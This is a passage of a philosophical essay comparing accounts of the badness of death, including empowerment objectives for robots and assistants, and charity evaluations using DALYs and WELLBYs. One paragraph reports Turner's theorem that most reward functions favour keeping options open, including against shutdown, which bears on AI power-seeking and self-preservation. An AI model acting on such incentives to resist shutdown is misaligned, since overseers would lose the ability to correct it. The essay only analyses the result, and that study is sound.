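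### Orders that can't be undone

Heitzig and Potham's robot gives people more room to make irreversible choices than Cannell's would. They expect it to obey irreversible orders eventually, because people can't attain the goals behind those orders if the robot never carries them out. It may first ask for confirmation, because the person might have made a mistake and because waiting leaves them in control for longer.

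In one example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong instruction 10 per cent of the time. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row it must hear the same instruction, and the count restarts if the person contradicts themselves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks for one confirmation, which reduces its chance of doing the wrong thing from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

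By the same formula, a person who makes more mistakes can face fewer checks. The robot would ask for two confirmations if the person erred 30 per cent of the time, but for none if they erred 49 per cent of the time. Someone that confused would often fail to confirm even the right order, so asking again would mostly cause delay. This is reasonable for everyday tasks but alarming when an order could kill someone. The formula treats a mistake only as a missed goal, so the number of checks is the same whether the order concerns the colour of a wall or a person's life.

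The calculation also assumes that the robot gives no weight to the person's power at later steps. If it does care about later power, it has to weigh what a person gains from having the means to harm themselves against what they might lose. Heitzig and Potham expect it to provide the means only if it believes the person will most probably not use them for harm. It would be even more reluctant to give someone the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequalities in power.

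A rough calculation shows how strict this is. Suppose someone can attain any of sixteen goals with certainty, and the power to end their own life would be a seventeenth. It would raise their score from 4 bits to log₂ 17, or about 4.09. Having the power for one year would gain them 0.09 bits, while using it would lose them 4 bits a year for the next thirty years, or 120 in total. If the bits are simply added up, the robot should withhold the power when there is more than about a 0.07 per cent chance that they will use it. Heitzig and Potham's formula is stricter, because it gives more weight to low power.

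This caution is right for a healthy person in a passing crisis. But the calculation does not include suffering, so the threshold is the same for someone with sixteen options who is in unbearable, untreatable pain.

### Whether the power to stop is itself an option

The calculation gives the power to end one's life a small positive value, so that power counts as an option before anyone uses it. A defender of the option-loss account could use this to soften its conclusion. A person who can decide when their life ends has more options than one who can't, and an AI that took the choice away would be disempowering them. The defender can then explain why keeping someone alive against their will is bad, even though the account implies that death is the loss of everything.

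The problem with this account is that it treats the power to stop living as valuable but using that power as worthless. An ordinary option is worth having because using it might turn out to be best. Suppose someone has lived 500 good years, and the rest of their life is equally likely to be worth 400 units or −600. If they have to go on, the expected value is −100. If they can wait to find out which it will be, and stop if it is the bad one, the expected value is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 0 = 200. The power to stop is therefore worth 300 units, even if they never use it.

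The power to stop has this value only because one of the two futures is worse than death. If every possible future scored zero or more, stopping would never be an improvement, and the power to stop would be worth nothing by this calculation. Empowerment scores every future at zero or more. It still gives the person 0.09 bits for the extra outcome, even though, by the same measure, they could never gain by using that option.

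Heitzig and Potham's work suggests another way to rescue the account. They show that a robot that can make binding commitments will generally do so, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. A robot could promise not to obstruct a considered decision to stop living, and the promise would add to the person's power every year until they used it. But a robot that looks far ahead would also count the power lost in the years after the person's death, so by the calculation above it would make the promise only to people who were almost certain never to use it.

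Designers could avoid this by measuring the person's options once, at the start, and holding the robot to whatever it promised then. The robot would let JenniferRM stop after 500 years. But preserving options couldn't justify keeping the promise at that point, because breaking it would preserve more. The designers would need another reason, such as the person's autonomy or how good the remaining years would be for them.

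## How bad death is at different ages

A robot that protects people's options will sometimes be able to save only one of two people, and its objective then has to rank their deaths. Doctors and charities face the same choice and often decide by age.

To compare the views, suppose that a newborn has 80 good years ahead, a 20-year-old has 60 and an 80-year-old has five, and that each year is worth 1 unit of welfare. Suppose also that the psychological ties between each person now and the years they would lose average 0.1 for the newborn, 0.7 for the 20-year-old and 0.9 for the 80-year-old. For options, suppose that children under ten can't make choices that change anything, and that everyone else makes one effective yes-or-no choice a year, worth 1 bit. The objective adds up the bits for every year within its horizon.

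| Loss in dying | Newborn | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Life comparative account | 80 | 60 | 5 |
| Time-relative interest account | 8 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Options, horizon of 5 years | 0 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| Options, horizon of 30 years | 20 bits | 30 bits | 5 bits |
| Options, horizon of 80 years | 70 bits | 60 bits | 5 bits |

An Epicurean can't use the badness of death to choose between these people. But an Epicurean who adopts McMahan's reconciliation strategy can still compare how good it would be for each of them to live on, which gives the same figures as the second or third row.

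On the time-relative interest account, the 20-year-old loses about five times as much as the newborn. This ranking is fairly secure, because the newborn's ties would have to average more than 0.52 to reverse it. The ranking of the newborn and the 80-year-old is much less secure, because it depends on a difference in ties too small for anyone to measure. If the newborn's ties average 0.05 instead of 0.1, the newborn loses only 4 units, which is less than the 80-year-old loses.

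The ranking of deaths by lost options depends on the horizon. With a horizon of five years, the newborn loses no options by dying, and the robot has no reason to save the 20-year-old rather than the 80-year-old. The newborn's loss exceeds the 20-year-old's only when the horizon is longer than 70 years, which is far longer than designers can usually manage. Even then, the newborn's high score depends on treating choices it can't yet imagine as options it has now. The time-relative interest account discounts the newborn's future for this kind of psychological distance, but the option-loss account doesn't.

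We can't tell from these rows when it would be better for a particular person to die. Millum discusses a case of McMahan's in which a doctor can save a day-old infant whose condition will certainly kill him at about 35. If the infant dies now, with ties of 0.1, he loses 35 × 0.1 = 3.5 units. If he dies at 35, and would otherwise have had 45 more years with ties of 0.7, he loses 31.5. Saving him therefore makes his eventual death nine times worse, but the doctor should obviously save him. McMahan explains that the infant's present interest in living, though weak, favours saving him, and that he will never have a later interest that an early death would have served better.

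### Discounting by date and discounting by person

Many objectives also discount the future, but a discount factor cannot replace psychological ties. If each year counts for 0.97 of the year before, the newborn loses 30.4 units on the life comparative account, the 20-year-old 28.0 and the 80-year-old 4.7. The gap between the two youngest almost closes, but no discount factor can reverse it, because their next 60 years count equally and the newborn loses 20 more.

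Psychological ties can make a 20-year-old's death worse than a newborn's, even if the newborn loses more years of life, because the ties depend on the person as well as the date. The year 2060 is equally far away for both, but the 20-year-old already has memories, plans and a character that may last until then.

When the loss is measured in options, a discount factor can reverse the order, because all the newborn's choices lie at least ten years away. Over the full 80 years, a factor of 0.97 gives the newborn 21.7 bits and the 20-year-old 28.0, compared with 70 and 60 without discounting. Any factor below about 0.989 reverses the order. So a discount of little more than 1 per cent a year is enough to make a robot save the 20-year-old instead of the newborn, and a designer might have chosen that discount for reasons unrelated to children.

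The two kinds of discount also treat future victims differently. Millum thinks someone who plants a bomb in a kindergarten is equally guilty of murder whether it goes off tomorrow or in six years, when it will kill children who don't exist yet. Discounting by a factor of 0.97 a year would make the later deaths count for about a sixth less. The time-relative interest account gives both sets of deaths the same weight, for the reason Millum gave in reply to Broome.

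Discounting by date, however, misses changes within a person. If two 60-year-olds each have ten good years ahead, but one will lose all memory next week, discounting by date gives them the same loss if they die now. If that person's ties to the years after the memory loss are 0.1, the time-relative interest account puts their loss at about 1 unit and the other person's at close to 10. People who think personal identity is what matters will see this as a reason to prefer discounting by date, or not discounting at all.

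### Age in measures of disease

Health planners have to compare deaths with illnesses, and many of them use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life. The measure combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health, and slides by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that evaluates charities, write it in this form:

*DALYs = f(deaths × remaining life expectancy) + cases × disability weight × duration*

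The disability weight runs from 0 for no disability to 1 for full disability. The function f represents an account of how bad death is. If f leaves the years lost unchanged, the measure follows the life comparative account. If f reduces the years lost by the very young, the results resemble those of the time-relative interest account. If f is always 0, the measure is Epicurean.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health losses worldwide, has changed how it weighs deaths at different ages. According to *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant and McGuire's 2022 report for the Happier Lives Institute, versions of the study from 1990 to 2010 counted death as worst at age 10. The version for 2010 to 2015 counted an infant's death as worse than a 10-year-old's, but gave stillbirths no weight.

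The Institute's slides describe this as a move from a time-relative view to a deprivation account. That is a fair description of the rankings, but planners could produce a peak at 10 without any view about psychological ties. They could use age weights, which make a year count for more or less depending on how old someone is when they live it. Suppose years before the age of 10 count for nothing and later years count for 1. A newborn and a 10-year-old then both lose 70, because the newborn would also have lived through every year that the 10-year-old loses. If planners add a discount factor of 0.97 a year, the newborn loses 21.7, the 10-year-old 29.4 and the 20-year-old 28.0, so 10 becomes the worst age to die. The calculation is the same as for discounted options.

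Dropping such weights is attractive because a year of life then counts the same whoever lives it. But if a premature infant who dies loses 80 years and a 10-year-old loses 70, saving ten premature infants (800 years) then takes priority over saving eleven 10-year-olds (770 years), which McMahan calls a terrible mistake.

He also thinks counting from birth is arbitrary, though he sees why it is politically convenient. A baby who dies an hour before birth adds nothing to the burden of disease, and one who dies an hour afterwards adds 80 years. Plant and McGuire make a similar point by comparing a 35-week-old child outside the womb with a 36-week-old child inside it. If planners moved the line back to the start of consciousness and followed the life comparative account, they would have to put 28-week-old fetuses ahead of a greater number of 10-year-olds. A gradual account doesn't need such a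 sharp line, because the loss is small just before and just after the starting point, wherever that is.

### How quickly the loss rises after birth

Millum defends a gradual account on which the badness of death rises after birth, peaks, and then falls as people have fewer years left. The dispute is over when the peak comes.

Millum thinks a typical five-year-old is developed enough for her future to matter fully. She understands past and future, has lasting memories, tells fact from fantasy, and can form close friendships, feel guilt and fear death. She may already love music in a way that will last all her life. Millum thinks requiring more would commit us to the elitist view that people's futures don't fully matter until they have sophisticated projects.

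McMahan is less sure. He grants that the peak may come before adolescence and that it may be a plateau. But he thinks an infant's death is less bad because the infant has invested nothing in the future, has no categorical desires, and has a life without narrative structure. Someone who gives these factors a lot of weight will put the peak later, since a five-year-old has invested very little. Millum's warning about elitism then becomes more pressing, because some adults have few projects and little ambition, and hardly anyone thinks this makes their deaths matter less.

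The age at which psychological ties are assumed to be complete makes a large difference for young children. Plant and McGuire model ties that grow steadily until they are complete, and apply the model to a five-year-old who would otherwise live to 70. If ties are complete at age 5, saving the child is worth 65 years of good life. If they are complete at 15, it is worth 21 years, and if at 25, 12 years. Two people who both accept the time-relative interest account can therefore differ by a factor of five on the value of saving the same child.

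Gradual accounts also affect how planners weigh deaths against disabilities. Millum imagines a hospital with too little of a drug for an illness that kills some newborns and blinds others. One dose fully cures any of them. With the figures from his example of the newborn left with a disability, including the multiplier of 0.25 for a newborn's death, curing a baby who would go blind prevents 40 DALYs and saving a baby who would die prevents 20. So on this gradual account the hospital does twice as much good by preventing blindness, although for any one baby it is worse to die than to be blind. On the life comparative account, curing a baby who would go blind still prevents 40 DALYs, but saving a baby who would die prevents 80, so the hospital should save lives.

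Millum welcomes this result because anyone who compares deaths with disabilities must sometimes favour treating a disability. He adds that the babies who would die are plausibly worse off than the others, which is a separate reason to save them. Many doctors would still find it very hard to let one baby die so that another could see. That reaction counts against a multiplier as low as 0.25, though it might also come from a duty to rescue that doesn't depend on how much each baby would lose.

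### Asking people how much a death matters

Another approach is to ask people instead of choosing an account. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2020) published "moral weights" that combine survey results with other judgments. Plant and McGuire report that GiveWell surveyed its staff, its donors and the people its charities help, and that under the resulting weights, saving a child aged five to nine is equal in value to doubling someone's consumption for 134 years. The new weights were slightly higher for young children, relative to people over five, than the old ones. This was the main reason why the estimated cost-effectiveness of three life-saving charities, relative to giving people cash, rose by 4 to 13 per cent.

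Such answers are hard to interpret as evidence about what the dead lose. GiveWell itself asks whether a death is bad because it violates someone's strong preference to live or because it leaves loved ones grieving. Someone who thinks a ten-year-old's death is worse than an infant's might have either reason, or might find the ten-year-old easier to imagine as a person. Plant and McGuire also complain that GiveWell doesn't explain publicly why anyone should choose one set of weights over another.

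They work in the opposite direction, starting from each account of death and calculating which charity does the most good. To compare extending lives with improving them, they use the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. They also need a neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for someone. If Bob rates his life at 6, an extra year is worth 6 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0 but only 1 if it is 5.

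Small surveys give different neutral points. In one British sample of 75 people, respondents preferred death to life below about 2 out of 10. The neutral point was 0.56 in a survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and 25 out of 100 in preliminary results from 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China. A neutral point of 5 seems too high, because average life satisfaction in Rwanda is about 3, yet 90 per cent of Rwandans say they are happy or very happy. A neutral point of 0 implies that nobody's life can be worse than death.

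### Bednets against therapy

Plant and McGuire compare three charities. The Against Malaria Foundation saves lives by providing bednets, StrongMinds treats depression with group therapy, and GiveDirectly gives cash to people in poverty. They estimate that therapy produces 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and cash produces 8. These two estimates don't depend on our view of death.

The figure for bednets starts from an average malaria victim who dies at 20 and would otherwise have lived to 70 with a life satisfaction of 4.95. With a neutral point of 0, preventing that death is worth 50 × 4.95, or about 247 WELLBYs. At $3,000 per death prevented, that comes to about 83 WELLBYs per $1,000. Higher incomes for people who avoid malaria add about 4, and sparing families grief adds about 2.

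| WELLBYs per $1,000 from bednets | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Life comparative account | 90 | 6 |
| Time-relative interest account, ties complete at 5 | 56 | 6 |
| Time-relative interest account, ties complete at 25 | 44 | 6 |
| Epicurean view | 7 | 7 |

Bednets beat therapy only on the life comparative account, and only if the neutral point is below about 0.75. If the neutral point is 5, saving a life is slightly bad on every account except the Epicurean one, because the average person saved would live just below the neutral point.

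Plant and McGuire's discount for young children may be too small. They note that 58 per cent of those who die of malaria are under five, with an average age of one and a half, and that the others average 46. The published figures match a calculation in which every victim loses 50 years and the discount applies to the children's share of the deaths. But at these ages the children lose more than 68 years each and the older victims about 24, so most of the lost years are the children's, which the account discounts. Using the separate ages lowers 56 to about 43 and 44 to about 27. Plant and McGuire say that simulating the ages made no significant difference, but this is hard to reconcile with the averages they give.

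They don't recommend any of the accounts, but they discuss what an unsure donor might do. One method is to average the results, weighted by the donor's confidence in each view. Suppose the neutral point is 0 and a donor is torn between the life comparative account and the time-relative account with ties complete at 5. On the published figures, bednets are a better choice than therapy if the donor is more than about 62 per cent confident in the life comparative account. If the alternative is the Epicurean view, the donor needs to be about 85 per cent confident in the life comparative account. Another method is to split the money in proportion to confidence, so that someone with 30 per cent confidence in the life comparative account gives 30 per cent to bednets.

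The estimates for the charities have since changed by as much as switching between accounts would change them. The Happier Lives Institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* (2025) puts StrongMinds at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, about half the earlier estimate, though this would rise to 90 if the cost of treatment fell to $20 a person, as the charity expects. The 2022 estimates for bednets are higher than 40 even on the time-relative interest account with a neutral point of 0. With the separate ages, they are higher only if psychological ties are complete by about age 5.

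Relying on that comparison would be unfair, because the Institute has not updated its bednet estimate in the same way. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) describes an attempt to update it using assumptions from the Institute's evaluation of Taimaka, a charity that treats malnourished children in Nigeria. The resulting estimate was highly uncertain, but it put bednets roughly level with the Institute's top charities. The increase came from the benefits to people who live, which matter on every account of death, including the Epicurean one.

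In its reply, the Happier Lives Institute accepted that its assumptions had been inconsistent and said it would revisit the estimate. But it doubted that the benefits were so large. The evidence comes from two studies of mid-twentieth-century campaigns against malaria in the United States and India, which found that avoiding a year of malaria raised later income by about 2 per cent. Nobody has published direct evidence on whether people who avoid malaria as children are more satisfied with their lives decades later.

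The account of death still matters a great deal for a charity that saves very young children. The Happier Lives Institute rates Taimaka at 68 WELLBYs per $1,000, and its *How treating malnutrition impacts happiness* estimates that people who accept a deprivation account that puts a high value on saving young lives would add another 66. A donor who accepts the time-relative interest account would add much less, and an Epicurean would add nothing for the children's own sake. In *Giving to others*, Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by leaving the Against Malaria Foundation out of their comparison of 24 charities, and listed the choice between extending and improving lives among the open questions.

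## Whether the loss is of options or of the life one would have lived

Deprivation accounts generally count only the life a person would have led. The estimates for bednets do the same, so they leave out anything a malaria victim could have done but would not have done. Empowerment includes those options as well.

### Sixteen modest lives against two good ones

Suppose Ada can bring about any one of sixteen outcomes, each worth 1 unit of welfare to her, and Omar can bring about only two, worth 10 and 9 units to him. Ada has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment and Omar has 1 bit, so on the option-loss account Ada's death is four times worse for her than Omar's is for him. On the life comparative account, Ada loses 1 unit and Omar loses 10, or 9 if he would have chosen the lesser outcome, so his death is nine or ten times worse than hers.

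Small changes to the example make the two measures differ more. If Omar loses access to the outcome worth 9, which he was never going to choose, his death still deprives him of 10 units on the life comparative account. But he now has 0 bits, so he loses nothing on the option-loss account. If Ada gains access to sixteen more outcomes, each a disaster worth −5, her loss on the option-loss account rises from 4 bits to 5. Her loss on the life comparative account stays at 1 unit, because she would never choose any of the disasters.

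Still, people often mourn what someone could have done. Imagine a heroin addict who dies at 20. Each of his next fifty years would have been worth 1 unit if he had kept using and 8 units if he had quit. His parents seem to mourn a loss of 400 units, not 50. A deprivation account can explain much of this by weighting each possible future by its probability. If he had a 30 per cent chance of quitting, his expected loss is 0.3 × 400 + 0.7 × 50 = 155 units. If he had no chance of quitting, he had already lost the better life to addiction before he died.

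The disagreement is sharpest over contented people with few options. Marta is 60 and keeps goats in a mountain village. She cannot leave, and no other way of life is open to her. She has twenty more years to live, worth 8 units each. On the life comparative account, she would lose 160 units by dying now. If we measure her empowerment by the number of lives she can choose between, it is 0 bits, and she would lose nothing.

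### Whether people want options or what options bring

As part of his case for empowering people, Cannell says that our drives for power, knowledge, social status, curiosity and even fun can all be derived from a drive for empowerment. A commenter on his post replied that this could mean two things. The first is that people seek fun because they expect it to empower them, which is false, since people and animals play long before they have any basis for knowing that play will make them more capable. The second is that evolution gave us a taste for fun because it tended to lead to empowerment, and empowerment to more offspring. The commenter accepted the second claim. But people still want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves, so an AI that aimed only at empowerment would want different things for us than we want for ourselves.

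Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second claim, but this does not answer the objection. The origin of a desire does not determine what is good for the person who has it. If it did, what is good for us would be having offspring, because evolution favoured empowerment only as a means to that. Marta is past having children, so she would then lose nothing by dying.

Another complaint was that an AI that aims to make you powerful will favor your acquiring resources but not your spending them. Cannell accepted that this is true of some choices, such as buying an expensive meal to eat at home alone. He suggested that an AI could learn what people want in the short term and rely on empowerment for the long term. But every day in the long term eventually becomes the present, and a plan that always favors keeping options for later never uses them.

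Suppose a miser could buy any one of a thousand things with his savings but would have died at 90 without touching them. If he dies at 60, he loses about 10 bits of options. On a deprivation account, the savings add to his loss only if having them made him feel secure, and then he loses the feeling of security.

### Options as a stand-in for unknown goods

The best reply to these objections is that options stand in for goods that nobody can identify yet. An assistant may know which outcomes a person can reach without knowing which of them the person would value. It can't calculate what the person would lose by dying, but it can estimate the loss by averaging how much they could attain under each set of goals they might have. Cannell makes the related point that people's values change, so errors in any model of them grow over time, and an assistant that allows for this will end up with a very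 wide spread of possible values.

To assess the reply, suppose the assistant thinks that each outcome's value to the person is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and that the person will choose the best outcome. With n outcomes, the best one is worth n/(n + 1) on average.

| Outcomes the person can reach | Empowerment | Average loss if being dead is worth 0 | Average loss if being dead is worth 0.5 |
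|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 0.94 | 0.44 |

If being dead is worth 0, someone with sixteen outcomes loses more than someone with two, but only 1.4 times as much, not four times. The gap is wider if the assistant thinks a few outcomes might be extremely valuable. If values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so that higher values are always possible but increasingly rare, the best of one, two and sixteen outcomes is worth 1, 1.5 and 3.4 on average. Each doubling of the number of outcomes adds between 0.5 and 0.7, so the loss rises roughly linearly with the number of bits. But the loss starts from 1, not 0, because a person with no choice still gets an outcome, which may be a good one.

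This average is close to a measure that Alexander Turner and several colleagues used to study whether AI agents would seek power. They define a state's power as roughly the average, over many possible reward functions, of the most reward an agent could collect from that state. Their main theorem, as Clark (2026) reports it in *The Veto Variable*, is that in environments with certain symmetries, including many in which someone can shut down or destroy the agent, most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options available.

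Turner's measure does not match a person's loss for death itself. A reward function gives a value to every state, including the state that follows the agent's destruction. If that value comes from the same range as the others, being dead is worth 0.5 on average, the same as being stuck in any single living state. In the last column of the table, a person with one outcome therefore loses nothing by dying, as on the option-loss account, and the person with sixteen outcomes now loses 2.6 times as much as the person with two.

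Averaging over goals is a sensible way to treat a machine whose goals could be anything. Some goals are best served if the machine stops, and when it can reach only one other state, half of all reward functions favour stopping. With sixteen other states, only one in seventeen does. The support for survival therefore depends heavily on how many living states the machine can choose from, so averaging gives less support than one might expect. Clark also reports that the philosopher Gallow found that randomly selected desires do favour choices that leave more choices for later. But Gallow would not give better than even odds that an agent with such desires would promote its own survival.

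People's desires are not random in this way. We know that Marta enjoys her life and that nothing good happens to her once she is dead. If we set the value of being dead at 0, her loss is 0.5, but that zero is a further assumption and doesn't come from averaging over her possible goals.

An assistant that takes into account what it knows about death should do the same for suffering. If a patient in agony can reach two outcomes, each worth −8 plus some unknown amount between 0 and 1, the better of them is worth about −7.3 on average, which is worse than being dead, valued at 0. So the reply, if applied consistently, removes the guarantee that an empowerment maximizer never ranks death above life.

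The averages also assume that people know how to get what they want. A commenter on Cannell's post imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box, which scrambles whatever the person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions would have vast effects but be unlikely to produce a universe the person liked. Likewise, sixteen unmarked doors give as many bits as sixteen labelled ones, but someone who picks blindly gets 0.5 on average, however many doors there are, and not 0.94. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this mistake by estimating how well people can attain their goals, but it gives no weight to how good the goals are for them.

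The reply gives an assistant that knows almost nothing about a stranger a good reason to protect the stranger's options. But the reply explains the value of options by the goods they might lead to, so it doesn't support the option-loss account. Once the assistant learns that Marta's twenty years would be worth 8 units each, it no longer needs the average.

### Goods too unlikely to be losses

Any measure of what people could do has to limit which possibilities count. Cannell points out that typing certain strings of characters right now would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. You have no way to work out which strings, but a crude measure of empowerment would count the money as already yours. He proposes counting only the states that an agent could realistically reach.

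Deprivation accounts also need a limit, because we can nearly always imagine a better life than the one we have. Nagel thought setting this limit was the most serious difficulty for the view that death is always an evil.

Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, illustrates the difficulty with an example from Fred Feldman. Feldman imagines dying in a plane crash on the way to Europe, which leaves him with a life worth 500 instead of 1,100, and concludes that the crash would be a terrible misfortune. Draper accepts the subtraction but not the conclusion. If you had found Aladdin's lamp this morning, an omnipotent genie would have granted you three wishes. By Feldman's formula, not finding it has deprived you of far more than 600 units, but nobody would call this a misfortune or think you should be upset.

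Draper thinks that whether missing out on a good is a misfortune depends partly on how likely you were to get it. If jury duty makes you miss a long-awaited trip to Barcelona with your dearest friends, that is a misfortune, though perhaps not a great one. Draper is inclined to say that picking the wrong lottery numbers is not a misfortune. But it is one if you pick the right numbers and then drop the ticket down a storm drain on your way to collect the prize.

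Draper turns these judgments into a principle. Suppose you are highly likely to receive a large benefit, and you know this and hope for it. If some event prevents you from getting it and leaves you with a much worse life, then, other things being equal, the event is a misfortune for you and severe disappointment is a fitting response. Feldman's crash meets these conditions. Marta is in good health and expects her twenty years, so her death would meet them too if a rockfall killed her tomorrow. It makes no difference that she has only one life to look forward to.

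Weighting goods by their probability, as McMahan suggests, gives similar results without a cut-off. A one-in-ten-million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 units is worth 0.0001 units, whereas the ticket in the storm drain was worth nearly 1,000. Empowerment, by contrast, is lower when the world is unreliable, but it gives full weight to an outcome that the person would choose once in ten thousand times.

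Missing out on a good can still be a loss even if the good was unlikely, and Draper offers the principle as only one way for something to be a misfortune. In a world full of plague, a child might never have been likely to grow up, but we would still think it terrible for the child to die. Draper also considers a harder case, in which all humans inevitably lose the ability to enjoy anything for the last six months of their lives. It seems reasonable to be troubled by this, even though nobody could avoid it.

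One explanation is that people can flourish without a magic lamp, but nobody fares even reasonably well without enjoyment. Draper thinks there are substantial obstacles to arguing from this distinction that death in old age is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a similar suggestion, that missing a good may harm us only when the good is important for us to have. But taking away a genius's gifts, an example the encyclopedia raises, would presumably be harmful, so the distinction can't be the whole explanation. It does fit Marta's case, because she is faring well without fifteen other lives to choose from but would not be without the pleasures of the one she has.

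Timmerman gives unlikely goods more weight. In *Your death might be the worst thing ever to happen to you*, he suggests that each of us should have two attitudes to death. The first depends on when we can reasonably expect to die, and the second on how much "metaphysically possible good" we reasonably believe death precludes. Philosophers usually call anything that could have been the case metaphysically possible, even if it would break the laws of nature, so the phrase covers far more than the options people really have. For Marta, these goods include centuries of healthy life and travels she could never afford. She has as much reason for the second attitude as Ada does, despite having fifteen fewer options. The first attitude seems a better guide for choosing which of two people to save, since possible goods on this scale would hardly distinguish them.

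### What the person wanted

Desire-based accounts hold that what death takes from us depends on what we want, so they don't count the many things we could have but don't care about. In *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, McMahan describes a version based on Williams's categorical desires, the ones that give us a reason to go on living. On this version, death is bad for someone because it prevents the satisfaction of their categorical desires about how their own life should go, provided those desires would probably have been satisfied otherwise. If a novelist's book was never going to succeed, the novelist suffers a misfortune, but death does not cause it.

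An Epicurean can repeat Lucretius's point that the dead no longer want anything. McMahan's answer is close to the one Parfit gave Partridge. If you want to bring up your child well, taking a pill that removed the desire would be no substitute for doing so. Losing the desire this way is bad for you if you survive, and McMahan thinks it should also be bad for you if you cease to exist along with it.

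McMahan's own objections concern goods that the person doesn't yet want. An infant's few desires are for things like being held, and a sleeping infant presumably has no active desires. The account therefore seems to imply that death is bad for an infant who is awake but not for one who is asleep, which McMahan calls absurd. It also implies that an infant's death is normally no worse for the infant than a dog's death is for the dog.

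Adults also have future goods that they don't now desire. Some people agree to have a child only to please their partner and then find that being a parent matters more to them than anything they cared about before. McMahan thinks such goods may make up most of what a teenager with no interest in the concerns of middle age loses by dying, even if the teenager despises what he would later value.

Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, makes a similar objection with the case of Luna. If she had not died last year, she would have developed a deep interest in poetry and pursued it successfully for years. Her death seems bad partly because it took this from her, even though she never wanted it. Hedonists such as Bradley have a more basic reason to reject the account. They don't think fulfilling a desire is good in itself for anyone.

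Luna's case also helps to separate what people would have done from what they could have done. Suppose her brother died in the same accident. He had the same talent and the same books at home, so he could have taken up poetry, but he would have spent those years happily restoring boats. It seems natural to count restoring boats among the things he lost and odd to count writing poetry as well, but an option-loss account has to count both.

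A defender of desire-based accounts can say that death is also bad because it stops us from forming and satisfying new desires. McMahan notes that this seems to imply that never existing is even worse, since someone who never exists forms and satisfies no desires. Limiting the claim to people who already exist solves that problem, but then it adds nothing to the simpler claim that death deprives people of goods they would have come to value.

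McMahan does allow desire a smaller role. If two people have equally good futures and equally strong psychological ties to them, but one longs for what the future holds and the other is indifferent, most of us think the first loses more by dying. McMahan therefore proposes that, in addition to the discount for weak ties, a lost good counts for more if the person wanted it.

These views disagree about Marta only if she has no strong desires for the future. Suppose she enjoys each day as it comes and never thinks about next year. On a purely desire-based account, she has little to lose, just as Epicurus's satisfied person has nothing left to look for. On McMahan's view, she loses most of her 160 units, because she would have enjoyed the years when they came. Her loss is perhaps somewhat smaller than that of a neighbour who was looking forward to them.

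McMahan describes a contented creature that does seem to lose little by dying. It has intensely pleasant experiences but can't remember anything from a few seconds ago, has no idea of the future and can't act intentionally. McMahan explains our reaction by the lack of psychological ties between its experiences, though the creature also has no options, so the case might seem to support the option-loss account. Marta's case helps to test his explanation, because she has only one life open to her but remembers her childhood, recognises every goat and has kept the same friends for forty years. Few people would think that she has as little at stake as the creature does.

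### Freedom to live in ways worth valuing

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which gives options a more important place in well-being. It assesses well-being by what people are able to do and be, as well as by what they own or how satisfied they are. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn it into a formal model for judging whether AI systems really help people.

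The model's basic unit is a functioning, meaning something that a person may have reason to value doing or being, such as living in safe shelter. London and Heidari write

*b = f(x; s, c)*

where x stands for the person's resources, c for their characteristics, s for the conditions of their society, and f for the way they use the resources. The result, b, is a combination of functionings. A person's freedom is the set of all the combinations they could obtain by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. A house with two storeys is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but it may stop being safe as that person grows old. The person then has less freedom, although their resources are the same.

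Freedom in this sense resembles empowerment, since both depend on what a person could bring about. But London and Heidari include only functionings relevant to some plausible life plan. They criticise an earlier model of assistance for counting help with trivial goals that have no meaningful connection to the person's well-being. Sixteen television channels would give a housebound man 4 bits of empowerment, but they would add little to his freedom if he wanted to see his friends.

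They also reject measuring every part of a life on a single scale. They hold that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each of several distinct areas, and that a gain in one area need not make up for falling below the minimum in another. An empowerment score allows such trades because it counts every bit equally, whichever area it comes from. Without a single scale, however, their approach provides no number for how much someone loses by dying, so it would give little guidance to a robot that could save only one of two people.

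The approach is not a theory of death, but it implies that Marta may be below the minimum in some areas, however contented she is, if nobody taught her to read and there is no road out of the village. That is a reason to build the road and offer her lessons, but it does not mean she has less to lose by dying. Measuring her loss by the size of her set of options would imply that the deaths of people whom society has neglected matter less. Deprivation accounts have a similar problem, because neglect often makes people's lives less happy too, but they at least give full weight to the happiness Marta has.

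Sen compares a fasting person with a starving one. Both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat, and Sen thinks this difference matters to how well each is doing. Suppose Marta has a neighbour, Ilse, who inherited enough money to live in any of sixteen ways and chose to keep goats in the same village. Their next twenty years would contain the same pleasures, friendships and work.

Ilse has 4 bits and Marta has none, so on the option-loss account only Ilse has anything to lose. If only pleasures, friendships and work count, each loses 160 units. An objective list theorist who counts autonomy as a good can take an intermediate position. If living by her own choice is worth 1 extra unit a year to Ilse, she would lose 180 units by dying, and Marta would lose 160. Ilse's freedom then makes her death worse because it is one of the goods in the life she would have led.
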